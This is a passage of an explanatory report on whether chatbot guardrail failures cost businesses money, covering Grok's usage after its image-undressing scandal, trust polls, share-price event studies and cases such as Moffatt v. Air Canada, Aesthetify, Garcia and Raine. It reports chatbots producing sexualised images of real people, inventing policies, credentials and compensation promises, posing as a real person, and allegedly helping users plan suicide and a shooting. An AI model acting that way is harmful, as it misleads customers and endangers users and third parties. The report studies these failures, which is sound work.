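The analyst Nate Elliott suspects that promotion on X was the main cause of Grok's growth. Promotion can explain the climb from 1.6% to 12.0% during 2025. It explains the doubling of downloads in January less well, because Grok was already part of X by then. It can't explain the decline, because Grok stayed on X throughout.

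Demand for the images fits the timing of the spike much better. But heavy news coverage could have produced a similar spike by making people curious, including people who had no wish to undress anyone. Kantrowitz points out that 82% of Grok's weekly users were male, but this is weak evidence that demand for the images caused the spike, because the figure was 77.8% for Claude, which had no feature for undressing people in images.

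Republic World links the fall in downloads to the limits xAI imposed, and some newcomers who came for the images may well have lost interest once they had to pay. But people kept using Grok to make images. On 11 February, an xAI executive told staff that the company had generated 6 billion images in the previous 30 days, all after the paid-only rule began. Most may have been harmless, but people who wanted harmful ones could still get them from the separate chatbot.

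Competition is a more convincing explanation for the later months. Downloads of the eight biggest chatbot apps in the United States peaked in March, when Grok's were already falling, so Grok was losing market share while the market grew. Claude's share of daily American users rose from 1.3% in December to 16.6% in July. Grok's recovery in August coincided with a new model, Grok 4.6, although the investigations were still open and Virginia and Oregon had not yet sued. Even so, average time spent on Grok fell by 13.5% that month, while it rose by 6.8% for the other apps.

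Users can leave quickly for ordinary reasons. Microsoft's consumer Copilot app lost 84% of its daily American users between March and July, a steeper fall than Grok's, and Apptopia doesn't connect the loss with any scandal.

Some people surely left Grok because of the images, but nobody seems to have surveyed them. Grok has few paying customers, which may be related. In a Recon Analytics survey of 260,000 Americans, 0.174% paid for Grok in the second quarter of 2026, compared with more than 6% for ChatGPT, and another study found only 7% of companies actively using it. Companies might be avoiding a product that could embarrass them, which would support the commercial case for safety. They might also just prefer other tools for coding and emails, as Republic World suggests.

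The January rise is fairly good evidence that a chatbot can keep its users in the short run after a notorious failure, at least when the failure harms other people. The later fall does little to show that users eventually leave because of such a failure. Apptopia or xAI could learn more by splitting the totals according to how much people used Grok to make images. Distrust would be a likely cause of the fall if people who had never made an image left Grok faster than similar people left other apps, and the restrictions would be a likely cause if the people who made the most images left first.

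### Leaving over a company's conduct

Users may be more willing to leave over a company's decisions than over a guardrail failure. In early 2026, campaigners urged people to quit ChatGPT because of OpenAI's conduct. Claude's downloads peaked in March, soon after Anthropic's dispute with the American government became public.

The timing suggests that some people chose Claude because of what its maker had done, but Apptopia's totals don't include people's reasons. Claude's models were also improving, and any publicity can bring in users, as Grok's January figures show. By August, Claude's downloads were 57% below their March high. But its share of daily users had slipped only to 14.4%, eleven times its December share, so many of the people who tried it must have kept using it.

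Even if the company's conduct did drive the switch, the switch would be only a rough guide to whether users leave after a guardrail failure. A boycott starts with a decision that the company made openly and could reverse. Its supporters object to the company's values, whether or not the chatbot has given them a bad answer. They also know which rival they prefer and why, while someone who gets a false refusal from ChatGPT has no particular reason to think that Claude or Gemini would have answered.

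The Grok affair had features of both. The states that are suing say the company chose weak guardrails, which is a complaint about conduct. But many of the people in the photographs never had Grok accounts, so they couldn't hurt the company by cancelling.

### What polls can show

More Americans are using chatbots, even though most adults doubt that companies will develop and use AI responsibly. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, conducted from 17 to 23 February 2026, about a month after the height of the Grok scandal. About half used chatbots, substantially more than in the summer of 2024, and about a quarter used them daily. ChatGPT use had risen to 44% of adults, from 34% a year earlier. But about six in ten adults were not confident that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly.

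Some of the growth in use may come from a change in the wording of Pew's survey questions. Before 2026, Pew asked only people who had heard of chatbots whether they had ever used one. The increase is probably too large for this change to explain all of it.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports on a 2026 survey by Bentley University and Gallup that asked about trust in businesses generally. It found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but above the 2023 and 2024 levels. Among adults under 30, the figure fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

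In the Pew survey, 57% of people under 50 used ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older people, and adults under 30 were more likely than others to expect AI to harm society. Distrust and use can therefore both be high in the same group. This matches the interviews described earlier, in which people kept using chatbots they had never trusted. However, the survey results don't prove that the heavy users and the distrustful are the same people.

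Neither poll can show that scandals like Grok's caused the fall in trust. Gallup's question covers any business that uses AI, including a bank that screens loan applications and a shop that schedules its staff. Other worries also grew over the same period. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 73% to 79%, and Apptopia calls the fight over new data centres the loudest AI story of the summer. Someone who distrusts AI companies because a data centre raised their electricity bill would give the same answer as someone whose photograph Grok had altered.

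Six in ten adults who don't use chatbots told Pew that lack of interest was a major reason. Concerns about data privacy and accuracy came next. These people never became users, so their answers don't show why anyone leaves.

To connect distrust with a guardrail failure, researchers who survey the same people before and after it would also have to ask whether those people had heard about it. If trust in Grok fell only among those who had heard, and trust in other chatbots did not fall, the incident would be the likely cause. Pew already draws its respondents from a standing panel, so it could do this without recruiting anyone new.

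### How to measure investors' reactions

Investors' reactions are easier to date than users', because share prices can move within minutes of a news report. Researchers measure them with an *event study*, which starts from how a share would normally have moved that day. The difference is the *abnormal return*:

abnormal return = actual return − return predicted from the market.

A share that usually moves 1.2% for every 1% move in the market is predicted to gain 1.2% on a day when the market rises by 1%. If it falls by 0.8% instead, its abnormal return is −2.0%.

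Researchers then add up the abnormal returns over a few days around the event, in case the news leaked early or investors were slow to react. If the abnormal returns were −0.3% the day before, −2.0% on the day and +0.5% the day after, the *cumulative abnormal return* is −1.8%. For a company worth $50 billion, that is a loss of $900 million.

One incident is rarely enough to tell whether investors reacted to a failure. If a share's abnormal return typically varies by 2% a day, it will vary by about 3.5% over three days (2 × √3), so nobody could distinguish a 1% loss from ordinary variation. Averaging over 100 unrelated incidents would cut that variation to about 0.35%, making a 1% loss detectable.

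### Share prices after cyber-attacks and AI incidents

Cyber incidents are a useful comparison because they also involve a company's technology failing in public. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, by Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, covers 167 incidents at 73 companies on North American stock markets between 2012 and 2022. On average, the companies' shares fell 0.7% to 0.9% over three days, depending on the method.

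By the usual calculation, a loss of that size was unlikely to be chance. Maréchal and colleagues then made two corrections. The first allows for the fact that share prices swing more widely around big news, so that quiet days give too low an estimate of the noise. The second allows for companies' shares moving together, which makes the incidents less like independent pieces of evidence. Correlation multiplies the margin of error by

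√(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*),

where *n* is the number of companies and *r* is the average correlation between their abnormal movements. For the 48 companies in one of the main analyses, *r* was only about 0.012, but even that widens the margin by a quarter.

A result normally needs a test statistic of at least about 2 to count as significant. The statistics for the average loss were between 1.9 and 2.6 before the corrections and between 0.2 and 1.2 after both were applied. The average loss had not shrunk, but it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

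Data breaches seemed to be an exception, with an average loss of about 1.3%, or $1.9 billion. A few giant companies raise the dollar average, since the median loss was $105 million. The result could also be due to chance, because the researchers tested eleven types of incident and about one should pass their loosest test of significance by chance. An older study they cite gives the result some support. It found that share prices fell clearly after breaches of confidential data but not after other security breaches. If this carries over to chatbots, investors should worry more about a product that leaks customers' conversations than about one that gives customers bad advice.

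Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024), in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms*, studied AI incidents directly and found an average short-term loss of 21.04% across five firms, about 26 times the typical loss in the cyber study. A single firm can't account for this average, because if the other four had lost 1% each, it would have had to lose more than its entire value. Several firms must have lost a large share of their value within a short time, which would be an extraordinary response to an error in a bank's software. Other bad news in the same days is a more likely cause.

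The same study found that the loss spread to the rest of the financial industry, which fell by 0.13% over three days, a tiny drop compared with ordinary market movements. Firms with AI incidents also had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flow than other firms, but this may be because struggling banks make more mistakes. An AI incident at a bank also does not necessarily involve a chatbot or a guardrail.

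Suitable shares for an event study of chatbot failures are also hard to find. Google, Meta and Microsoft have listed shares, but chatbots are only part of their business. If a chatbot made up 2% of a company's value and a scandal destroyed a fifth of that, the share price should fall by 0.4%, which is too little to detect from one incident.

xAI had no listed shares when the Grok scandal broke, so no event study can measure what its investors thought. In February, SpaceX bought it in a deal that valued it at $250 billion, according to Reuters. This is weak evidence of investors' confidence, because Musk controlled both companies and the price didn't come from an open market.

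SpaceX gave a more informative estimate of the damage in the document it filed before selling shares to the public, where it put the legal risks related to Grok at more than €460 million, Clubic reports. That is about $525 million, or 0.2% of the value placed on xAI in February. The figure doesn't include any users or business customers lost because of the scandal, and the penalties could be larger. But an investor who accepted the estimate would have had little financial reason to sell because of the images, or to insist on better guardrails.

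## Liability of businesses whose customer chatbots give wrong or harmful answers

A legal claim may be the most direct way for a chatbot's bad answer to cost a business money if few customers leave after a failure and share prices barely move. In the few cases decided so far, Canadian and German judges have treated a customer chatbot's statements as the business's own. But the sums are small, the most detailed German ruling is open to appeal, and a Chinese court has refused to hold a developer to its chatbot's promise.

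### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares on 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued. But the page linked in its reply did not allow claims after travel.

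Moffatt bought two full-price tickets between Vancouver and Toronto and applied for the reduction within a week. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused the refund. Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal without a lawyer. The tribunal hears small claims of up to CA$5,000, according to the law firm Lerners.

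The claim was for *negligent misrepresentation*, which means carelessly giving someone false or misleading information. Moffatt had to prove five things:

1. Air Canada owed them a duty of care. It did, because it was selling them a service.
2. The information was untrue, inaccurate or misleading. The airline's own page contradicted it.
3. Air Canada was negligent. The tribunal found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
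4. Moffatt reasonably relied on the answer. They had no reason to know that one part of the website was right and another wrong.
5. That reliance caused a loss. Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare.

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". The notorious argument is therefore his interpretation, not a quotation from the airline. He wrote that the chatbot was just part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for the whole website.

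Rivers ordered the airline to pay CA$812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. The damages should have been $670.88 on his own figures, but he made two addition errors that each lowered them by $10, one in the total Moffatt paid and one in what the outbound flight should have cost.

### How far the ruling reaches

A small-claims ruling doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada defended this case poorly. It gave the tribunal no information about the kind of chatbot it used. It also relied on contract terms that it never produced, so Rivers rejected that defence for lack of evidence without deciding whether such terms could protect an airline. A company with test records and a clear contract might have a stronger defence.

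Air Canada's chatbot may not have used a language model, since Moffatt consulted it before ChatGPT came out and an outdated script could have produced the same answer. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, treats the decision as a small step beyond earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The difference hardly matters to a misled passenger, but whoever has to fix the chatbot needs to know whether to edit a script or add a guardrail to a hallucinating model.

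The ruling also bases compensation on what the wrong answer cost the person, which can be less than what the chatbot promised. The customer in the sofa example had already bought the sofa when the chatbot promised him a refund. Under this test, the shop might owe him only the cost of the van. To get the refund as well, he would probably have to show that the promise itself bound the shop.

### The clinic with the invented specialists

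A German case tested several of the defences that Air Canada had barely argued. Aesthetify, a chain of beauty clinics, had a chatbot that answered questions and booked appointments. In April 2025 somebody asked whether the company's two directors, doctors known from television as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and the chatbot said they were. When asked twice more about their titles, it gave them two others that don't exist in Germany. Each answer ended by offering an appointment.

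A consumer association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, sued and later published the judgment. On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm banned the claims, on pain of a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, and ordered Aesthetify to pay €260 for the association's warning letter as well as the costs of the case. It rejected three main defences:

- The chatbot acted autonomously. The judges replied that Aesthetify had chosen to use it and could control what it told customers. They took the repair as proof, since the company had quickly added an instruction to answer neutrally about specialist titles and a filter that suppressed the word "Facharzt" (specialist doctor).
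- An outside IT firm had built the chatbot and trained it only on Aesthetify's own, accurate content. The judges held that the company answers for its contractor, and that it should have foreseen such an obvious question.
- Customers know that AI makes mistakes. The judges found no such general knowledge. In their view, many consumers particularly trust a computer's answer because they think machines make fewer errors than people, and Aesthetify would hardly have installed a chatbot that it expected customers to distrust.

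The judges cited no research for that view of consumers, and the evidence on it is mixed. Most people in the German and Swiss survey described earlier said they checked ChatGPT's answers at least sometimes, but people who say they check don't always do so. People may also see less need to check when a clinic's chatbot describes the clinic's own doctors.

Using the repair as evidence seems a little harsh, because fixing the product is also the best way to restore trust. But a company that did not fix its chatbot would risk further breaches, so the ruling is not a good reason to delay a fix.

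The filter that stops the chatbot from using the word "Facharzt" may also make it withhold true answers from patients with good reason to ask. Aesthetify had advertised that some of its other doctors, not all of whom still worked there, did hold specialist titles. The court did not need to consider whether the filter blocked true answers, because the association had complained only about false claims.

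The law firm DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may in effect be holding companies strictly liable for the answers chatbots give on the companies' websites. This is a broad conclusion to draw from two cases. The Canadian test still requires negligence. The German case was about stopping misleading advertising, so no patient had to prove a loss, and the judges did not decide how to treat false answers that users provoke with leading questions. They also allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, and in June CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the judgment as not final.

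### False answers about other people

Two other German courts have applied similar reasoning when someone other than the user was harmed. A Hamburg court held the operator of Grok responsible after the chatbot falsely claimed on X that an association received government money, according to the OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026). The ruling covers false statements that the public can read.

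A Munich regional court issued an interim injunction against Google on 28 May 2026. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had wrongly accused a publisher of running subscription scams (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). The judges treated the summary as Google's own content rather than a list of other people's pages (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). They also rejected the argument that "users can check for themselves", a decision that Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, welcome as the accountability AI needs. Google planned to appeal (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*).

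Readers' ability to check the accusation would have been little help to the publisher. A careful reader might discover that it was false, but the publisher can't make every reader check.

### When a chatbot makes a promise

A chatbot's promise to pay raises different legal questions from a wrong statement about a policy. In June 2025 a man in China asked an AI app about a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he showed it evidence of the error, the app promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) in compensation if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for nearly 10,000 yuan of that amount.

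The man lost his case against the developer. According to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*, the court held that an AI system can't make legally binding promises by itself and that the developer had not authorised this one to make promises on its behalf. The man also couldn't show harm, because the false information hadn't affected any of his later decisions. The court refused to impose strict liability, partly because that might hold back innovation. Neither side appealed.

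This contradicts *Moffatt* less than it seems to, because a plaintiff who lost nothing would also have failed the Canadian test. The two chatbots also served different purposes. Users have no obvious reason to expect a general assistant to offer them 100,000 yuan, whereas passengers expect an airline's support chatbot to explain its refunds.

The American doctrine of *apparent authority* depends on that expectation. It can bind a company to an agent's promise if the company's own conduct led a reasonable customer to believe that the agent could make it. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* argues that this could apply to a branded chatbot in an official customer-service role. If so, the sofa customer would have a decent claim to his refund, but probably not if he had talked the chatbot into a promise that no reasonable customer would believe it could make.

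As of June 2026, DLA Piper knew of no American decision like the Canadian and German ones. But a 2025 California law, AB 316, bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They may still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable, what caused it, and how much of the fault was theirs.

Some businesses pay for a chatbot's mistake without a court ruling. In Canada, BMW Toronto's chatbot offered a customer named Giacomelli CA$27,162.79 for a used car. After an employee's miscommunication, the chatbot had mistaken the amount Giacomelli owed on the car for the dealer's price. The dealer honoured the offer after CBC News called, according to The Drive's *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3*. Despite the headline, no court forced it to. Giacomelli felt "embarrassed" and "angry" at having negotiated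 with a bot, so the money may not have fully repaired the damage to trust.

### Missing guardrails and recorded costs

New York City's chatbot for businesses, launched in October 2023, gave answers that conflicted with the city's own policies, even on basic topics. Stanley and Lettie (2024) note in *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots* that these answers could have led owners to break the law or kept people from learning their rights. The city added a disclaimer and described the launch as a period of testing.

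A fairly simple check might have caught each of these errors:

| Chatbot | Wrong answer | Check that might have stopped it | Recorded consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | Passengers could claim the reduced fare after travelling | A fixed answer taken from the current policy | CA$812.02 |
| Aesthetify | The directors were specialist doctors | Testing an obvious question before launch | Injunction, €260 and legal costs |
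| BMW Toronto | An offer based on the customer's debt | Staff approval of every offer | About $5,000 extra for the car |
| New York City | Advice that conflicted with city policy | Fixed or expert-reviewed answers about legal duties | A disclaimer |

Damage to reputation could easily exceed these sums, but people usually assert it without measuring it. Stanley and Lettie collected 52 incidents and state that most or all of them hurt the credibility of the organisations involved. They give a figure for only one, an 8% fall in Google's shares after an advertisement for its Bard chatbot contained a false claim in February 2023. The false claim did not come up in a customer's conversation, and the 8% is the raw fall, so it includes the effect of anything else that moved the shares.

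Air Canada's case was also widely publicised, according to National Magazine's *Proving AI’s misrepresentation*. In that article, Sookman asked whether the airline would have been better off settling, and added that nobody knew whether it had tried. The ruling partly answers this, as it records Air Canada's argument that it had given Moffatt a $200 coupon, which Moffatt said they had not accepted. As a hypothetical example, if the publicity lost the airline ten bookings with a profit of $100 each, the lost profit would exceed the award.

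### Who ends up paying

Customers usually bear the loss first, and many never get their money back. Moffatt waited 15 months and had kept a screenshot of the conversation. If an airline's chatbot misleads 1,000 passengers, costing them $650 each, and 2% of them pursue a claim and win, the airline pays $13,000 for $650,000 of harm. A consumer association can win a ban without individual customers suing, as in Hamm, but the ban doesn't compensate them.

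Losses can also be hard to attribute to a chatbot. A customer of the Dutch bank Bunq couldn't reach her savings for more than two months and blamed wrong advice from its chatbots and too little help from the bank. Kifid (2026), the Dutch body for financial disputes, upheld part of her complaint in March but awarded no damages. She had also complained about the handling of a data-protection request, so her partial success isn't clear evidence that the bank was responsible for its chatbots' advice.

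When a customer does win, the deployer normally pays first, because it dealt with the customer. Whether it can recover the money from the developer depends on their contract. An *indemnity*, which is a promise to cover the other party's losses from certain kinds of claim, helps the deployer only if it covers the kind of claim the customer brought. For example, an indemnity against copyright claims would not cover a clinic whose chatbot invents a medical title.

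Contracts may also cap what the developer owes. Suppose a pharmacy pays £20,000 a year for a model under a contract that limits the developer's liability to one year's fees. If wrong answers then cost the pharmacy £150,000, it can recover at most £20,000 from the developer, even if the fault was entirely in the model. The pharmacy bears the other £130,000 and can do little about the model except switch to another.

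A sensible split of liability between a shop and its chatbot's developer would depend on who controlled the source of the error. The shop should pay if it loaded an old returns policy, and the developer should bear at least some of the cost if the model misstated the correct one. But a small shop has little power to negotiate this split with a large developer, and may struggle to prove which error occurred.

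Insurance may not cover these losses, because insurers introduced exclusions for AI in 2025 and 2026. A broad exclusion could leave a business uninsured for bad advice its chatbot gives a customer, even if its policy would cover the same advice from an employee. This hardly matters for a single claim like Moffatt's, since the loss would often fall below the *excess*, the part of each claim that the business pays itself.

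The danger is that a chatbot can repeat the same error to many customers. If it makes a false promise to 5,000 customers and each promise costs the business £50, the total loss is £250,000. With an excess of £1,000 per claim, an insurer would pay £249,000 if the policy counted the error as one claim, and nothing if the policy counted 5,000 separate claims. A deployer should therefore check how its policy counts repeated errors, as well as whether it excludes AI.

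### What a deployer can do before launch

The cheapest precaution is to keep the language model from answering high-stakes questions. Stanley and Lettie suggest matching those questions to pre-approved replies and leaving the rest to the model. An airline could do this for refunds and a clinic for its doctors' qualifications. Tying answers to approved documents, which an earlier section described, is useful but not sufficient. Aesthetify, for example, maintained that its chatbot had learned only from accurate material.

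Testing should start with the obvious questions, asked neutrally and in many different wordings. If a chatbot answers a question correctly in all of *n* independent tests, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3 ÷ *n* (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). After 300 correct answers, that limit is about 1%, so if 10,000 customers ask the question in a year, up to about 100 of them could still get a wrong answer.

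A chatbot also needs limits on what it can promise. Autoblog's *BMW Dealer Pays Up After AI Chatbot Makes Costly X3 Offer* (2026) reports that BMW Toronto now leaves such offers to people. A shop might let its chatbot approve refunds of up to £50 and send larger ones to staff, which caps the cost of each error and spares most customers a wait.

Records help in court. Liang, in *Hangzhou AI hallucination case*, advises providers to log incidents and keep every version of their warnings and terms. More importantly for customers, a company that discovers one wrong answer can search its conversation logs for everyone else who got it and correct the mistake before they act on it.

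Dutch regulators want customers to know when they are dealing with a chatbot and to be able to reach a person. They also want companies to prevent "evasive, misleading or incorrect" answers, as DutchNews' *Chatbots can’t replace human customer service staff* (2025) reported. The regulators would therefore also object if a company tried to avoid lawsuits over false answers by making its chatbot dodge every question about refunds.

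### Whether a disclaimer lowers liability and trust

A general notice that "AI can make mistakes" seems to offer little protection in Canada or Germany. Air Canada was held liable even though its chatbot's answer linked to the correct policy, so small print at the bottom of the window probably wouldn't have protected it either. The courts in Hamm and Munich rejected arguments that users already know to be careful, and a general notice could do no more than remind them of that.

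Chinese courts give warnings more weight. Liang reports that providers there have so far defeated claims when they could show conspicuous, repeated warnings along with filters and other reasonable safeguards. The warnings were only part of the evidence of care, so a deployer shouldn't expect a warning alone to succeed.

A specific notice is more likely to protect the business than a general one. Under the Canadian test, the customer's reliance must have been reasonable. If a shop wrote beside the promised refund, "This isn't final until a member of staff confirms it by email," a customer who hired a van before the email arrived would have a weaker claim. The notice would also make customers less likely to hire a van that early.

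The effect on trust is harder to predict. In the model by Mayer and colleagues described earlier, people act on their trust only if it exceeds the risk they perceive. A customer who knows that the shop must honour its chatbot's answers risks little by following them, so needs little trust in the chatbot. A disclaimer shifts that risk back to the customer, so it should discourage reliance even among people who think the chatbot is as capable as before.

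It may not do so in practice. In the experiment on flattering chatbots described earlier, warning labels changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. If customer-service notices work the same way, the business would lose some goodwill and customers would still follow wrong answers. The notices might then help only with the company's legal defense.

General warnings also do little to calibrate trust, because they apply equally to good and bad answers. Suppose a shop's chatbot is right 99% of the time about opening hours and 80% of the time about refunds, and a customer believes 95% of what it tells him about each. If a general warning lowers that to 85%, the gap between his trust and the chatbot's accuracy shrinks from 15 percentage points to 5 for refunds but grows from 4 to 14 for opening hours. A warning shown only beside refund answers would improve his calibration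 on refunds without making him doubt the opening hours.

A deployer could test this cheaply by showing a general notice to some customers, a specific notice to others, and no notice to the rest. It could then compare how many in each group confirmed a refund with staff before acting, and how many acted on answers that later proved wrong.

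## Lawsuits against chatbot developers over harm to users

Families and state governments are suing chatbot developers over deaths, psychiatric crises and shootings, and one state is seeking more than $2 billion. As of early December 2026, no American court appears to have reached a verdict in any of these cases, so most of the accusations are untested. The most important ruling so far only allowed a case to continue.

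### What plaintiffs have to prove

Plaintiffs use five main legal theories. Each involves a guardrail that was missing or failed, and a user who depended on the product more than was safe.

| Theory | What the plaintiff must show | Guardrail in dispute | Role of trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective design | The product was less safe than ordinary users expect, or a safer design was practical | One the developer could have built, such as ending a dangerous conversation | Users expected more safety than they got |
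| Failure to warn | The developer knew or should have known of a danger and didn't warn users | A warning to the user or an alert to a parent | A warning might have made users more cautious |
| Negligence | The developer took less than reasonable care, and this caused the harm | Safety testing before release | The developer could foresee that people would depend on the product |
| Deceptive claims | A statement or omission was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer | One that works worse than advertised | The company won trust with a false claim |
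| Unlicensed practice of medicine | The chatbot did something the law reserves for licensed people | A block on personal diagnoses or on posing as a doctor | A professional manner invites a patient's trust |

The Florida Attorney General's Office argues in its *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI that ChatGPT's design is defective under both legal tests. It says ordinary consumers would not expect a chatbot to offer unprompted suggestions about self-harm or violence. It also argues that ChatGPT's dangers outweigh its benefits, and that OpenAI could have reduced those dangers by following its own scientists' advice on safety testing.

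The expectations test becomes harder for plaintiffs to meet as chatbots' failures become better known. If everybody knew that chatbots sometimes give dangerous advice, a company could argue that its product was as safe as people expected. The other test compares the product with a safer version, so it depends much less on what users believed.

A company's safety advertising can become the basis for a deception claim. Florida objects to OpenAI's statement that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", and to advertisements that showed ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm but did not disclose that it can be wrong. Some executives consider it good business to sell a product as safe, but doing so adds legal risk if its guardrails fail.

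These claims also let a state avoid the hardest question in many private suits, which is whether a better guardrail would have saved a particular person. Suppose 100 people died in similar circumstances, and a safeguard the chatbot lacked would have saved 30 of them. Each family normally has to show that the safeguard would more likely than not have saved their relative. If nobody can tell which 30 it would have saved, the chance in each case is 30%, and all 100 families could lose.

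A state seeking penalties for misleading claims doesn't have to prove what caused any one death. Florida can ask for up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and it alleges that tens of thousands of children under 13 in the state use ChatGPT. If a court counted one violation for each of 20,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $200 million.

Claims about medical practice depend on both what the chatbot did and how good its advice was. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). A licensing claim would be simplest against a chatbot that called itself a doctor. Since January 2026, California has banned AI products from implying that their advice comes from a licensed clinician.

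The theory is much harder to apply to general information. If explaining the risks of paracetamol counted as practising medicine, a developer's safest legal course would be to have its chatbot refuse to answer a parent whose toddler may have swallowed two tablets.

### How the companies defend themselves

A company sued over harm to a user can argue that the user broke its terms or tricked the chatbot, but American product law generally expects manufacturers to allow for misuse they can foresee. Teenagers predictably lie about their age and claim to be writing fiction, so a guardrail that any teenager can get around this way may itself be a defect.

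Developers can argue that the chatbot did not cause the harm, since the user may have been ill or in despair before the first conversation. American courts have also traditionally treated suicide as an independent act for which others are not liable, with some exceptions. Chat logs can help either side because they may record both the user's earlier distress and how the chatbot responded to it.

Character.AI argued that the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction, protects its chatbots' words. In its motion, quoted by the think tank AEI, the company noted that courts had dismissed similar claims against media companies, including some over a minor's suicide. It also argued that users have a right to receive the chatbots' speech.

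Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from liability for material that someone else provided. A chatbot composes its own replies, whereas a forum hosts posts that its users wrote. Keller Postman, the law firm that represents Florida, draws this distinction when it contrasts ChatGPT with "static content" elsewhere on the internet. The firm has an obvious interest, but the distinction seems sound. The Section 230 defence should be stronger when a chatbot only quotes a web page.

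In response to three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI told a federal court in October that chatbots aren't liable when criminals use factual information, and that ChatGPT isn't a product (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). If it isn't a product, no one can sue over its defective design. One plaintiff, whose husband died in the attack, alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. She replied that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI from her suit (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

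User trust matters less in the shooting cases because the victims weren't using ChatGPT. Like the people in Grok's pictures, they couldn't have protected themselves by trusting the chatbot less.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she alleged that the app manipulated users like him with disturbingly realistic characters, and that it "misrepresents itself as a real person" and even a lover. If she is right, the chatbot's design led him to trust it.

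Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case. When deciding such a request, an American judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim. Judge Anne Conway's ruling in May 2025 therefore did not find that the app had caused the boy's death.

The judge held that Character.AI is a product so far as the claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Under that distinction, a missing age check is clearly a defect and a character's gloomy opinion an idea. A safety classifier falls somewhere in between, because it is part of the app but classifies text by what it expresses.

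Conway was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that the chatbots' output is speech, according to Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment website. She let the company assert its users' right to receive that output, but left the question of whether it is speech for later evidence, MLex reported. She also kept Google, which Garcia accused of helping to develop the technology, in the case. But she dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Futurism.

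Free-speech advocates disliked the ruling. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls its First Amendment analysis cursory, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that it is mistaken. They have a point about the reasoning, because the court recognised a right to receive speech without deciding whether the chatbot's output was speech. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, expected the decision to encourage more suits but warned that early wins of this kind might give plaintiffs false hope.

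No higher court ruled on the matter. Garcia, Character.AI, its two founders and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, and the trial court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case for good cause (JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026)). That period ended in April, and neither side seems to have reopened the case.

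*Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) described the agreements with several families as "in principle". ABC17 News reported that the defendants settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available. The settlement left Conway's ruling as one trial judge's view, which other courts may follow or ignore.

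### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT, which he first used for schoolwork, became his closest confidant, drew him away from his family and helped him plan his death. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn and negligence.

According to the Raines, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. If so, detection was not the main problem, since even a 90% threshold would have caught 23 messages. The design question is what the product should have done after flagging them, such as ending the conversation or alerting a person.

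OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer that November. It argued that Adam had broken its terms, which required a parent's consent for users under 18 and banned self-harm content and attempts to get around safeguards. It also said ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times, and that his chats showed he had been at risk long before he used it.

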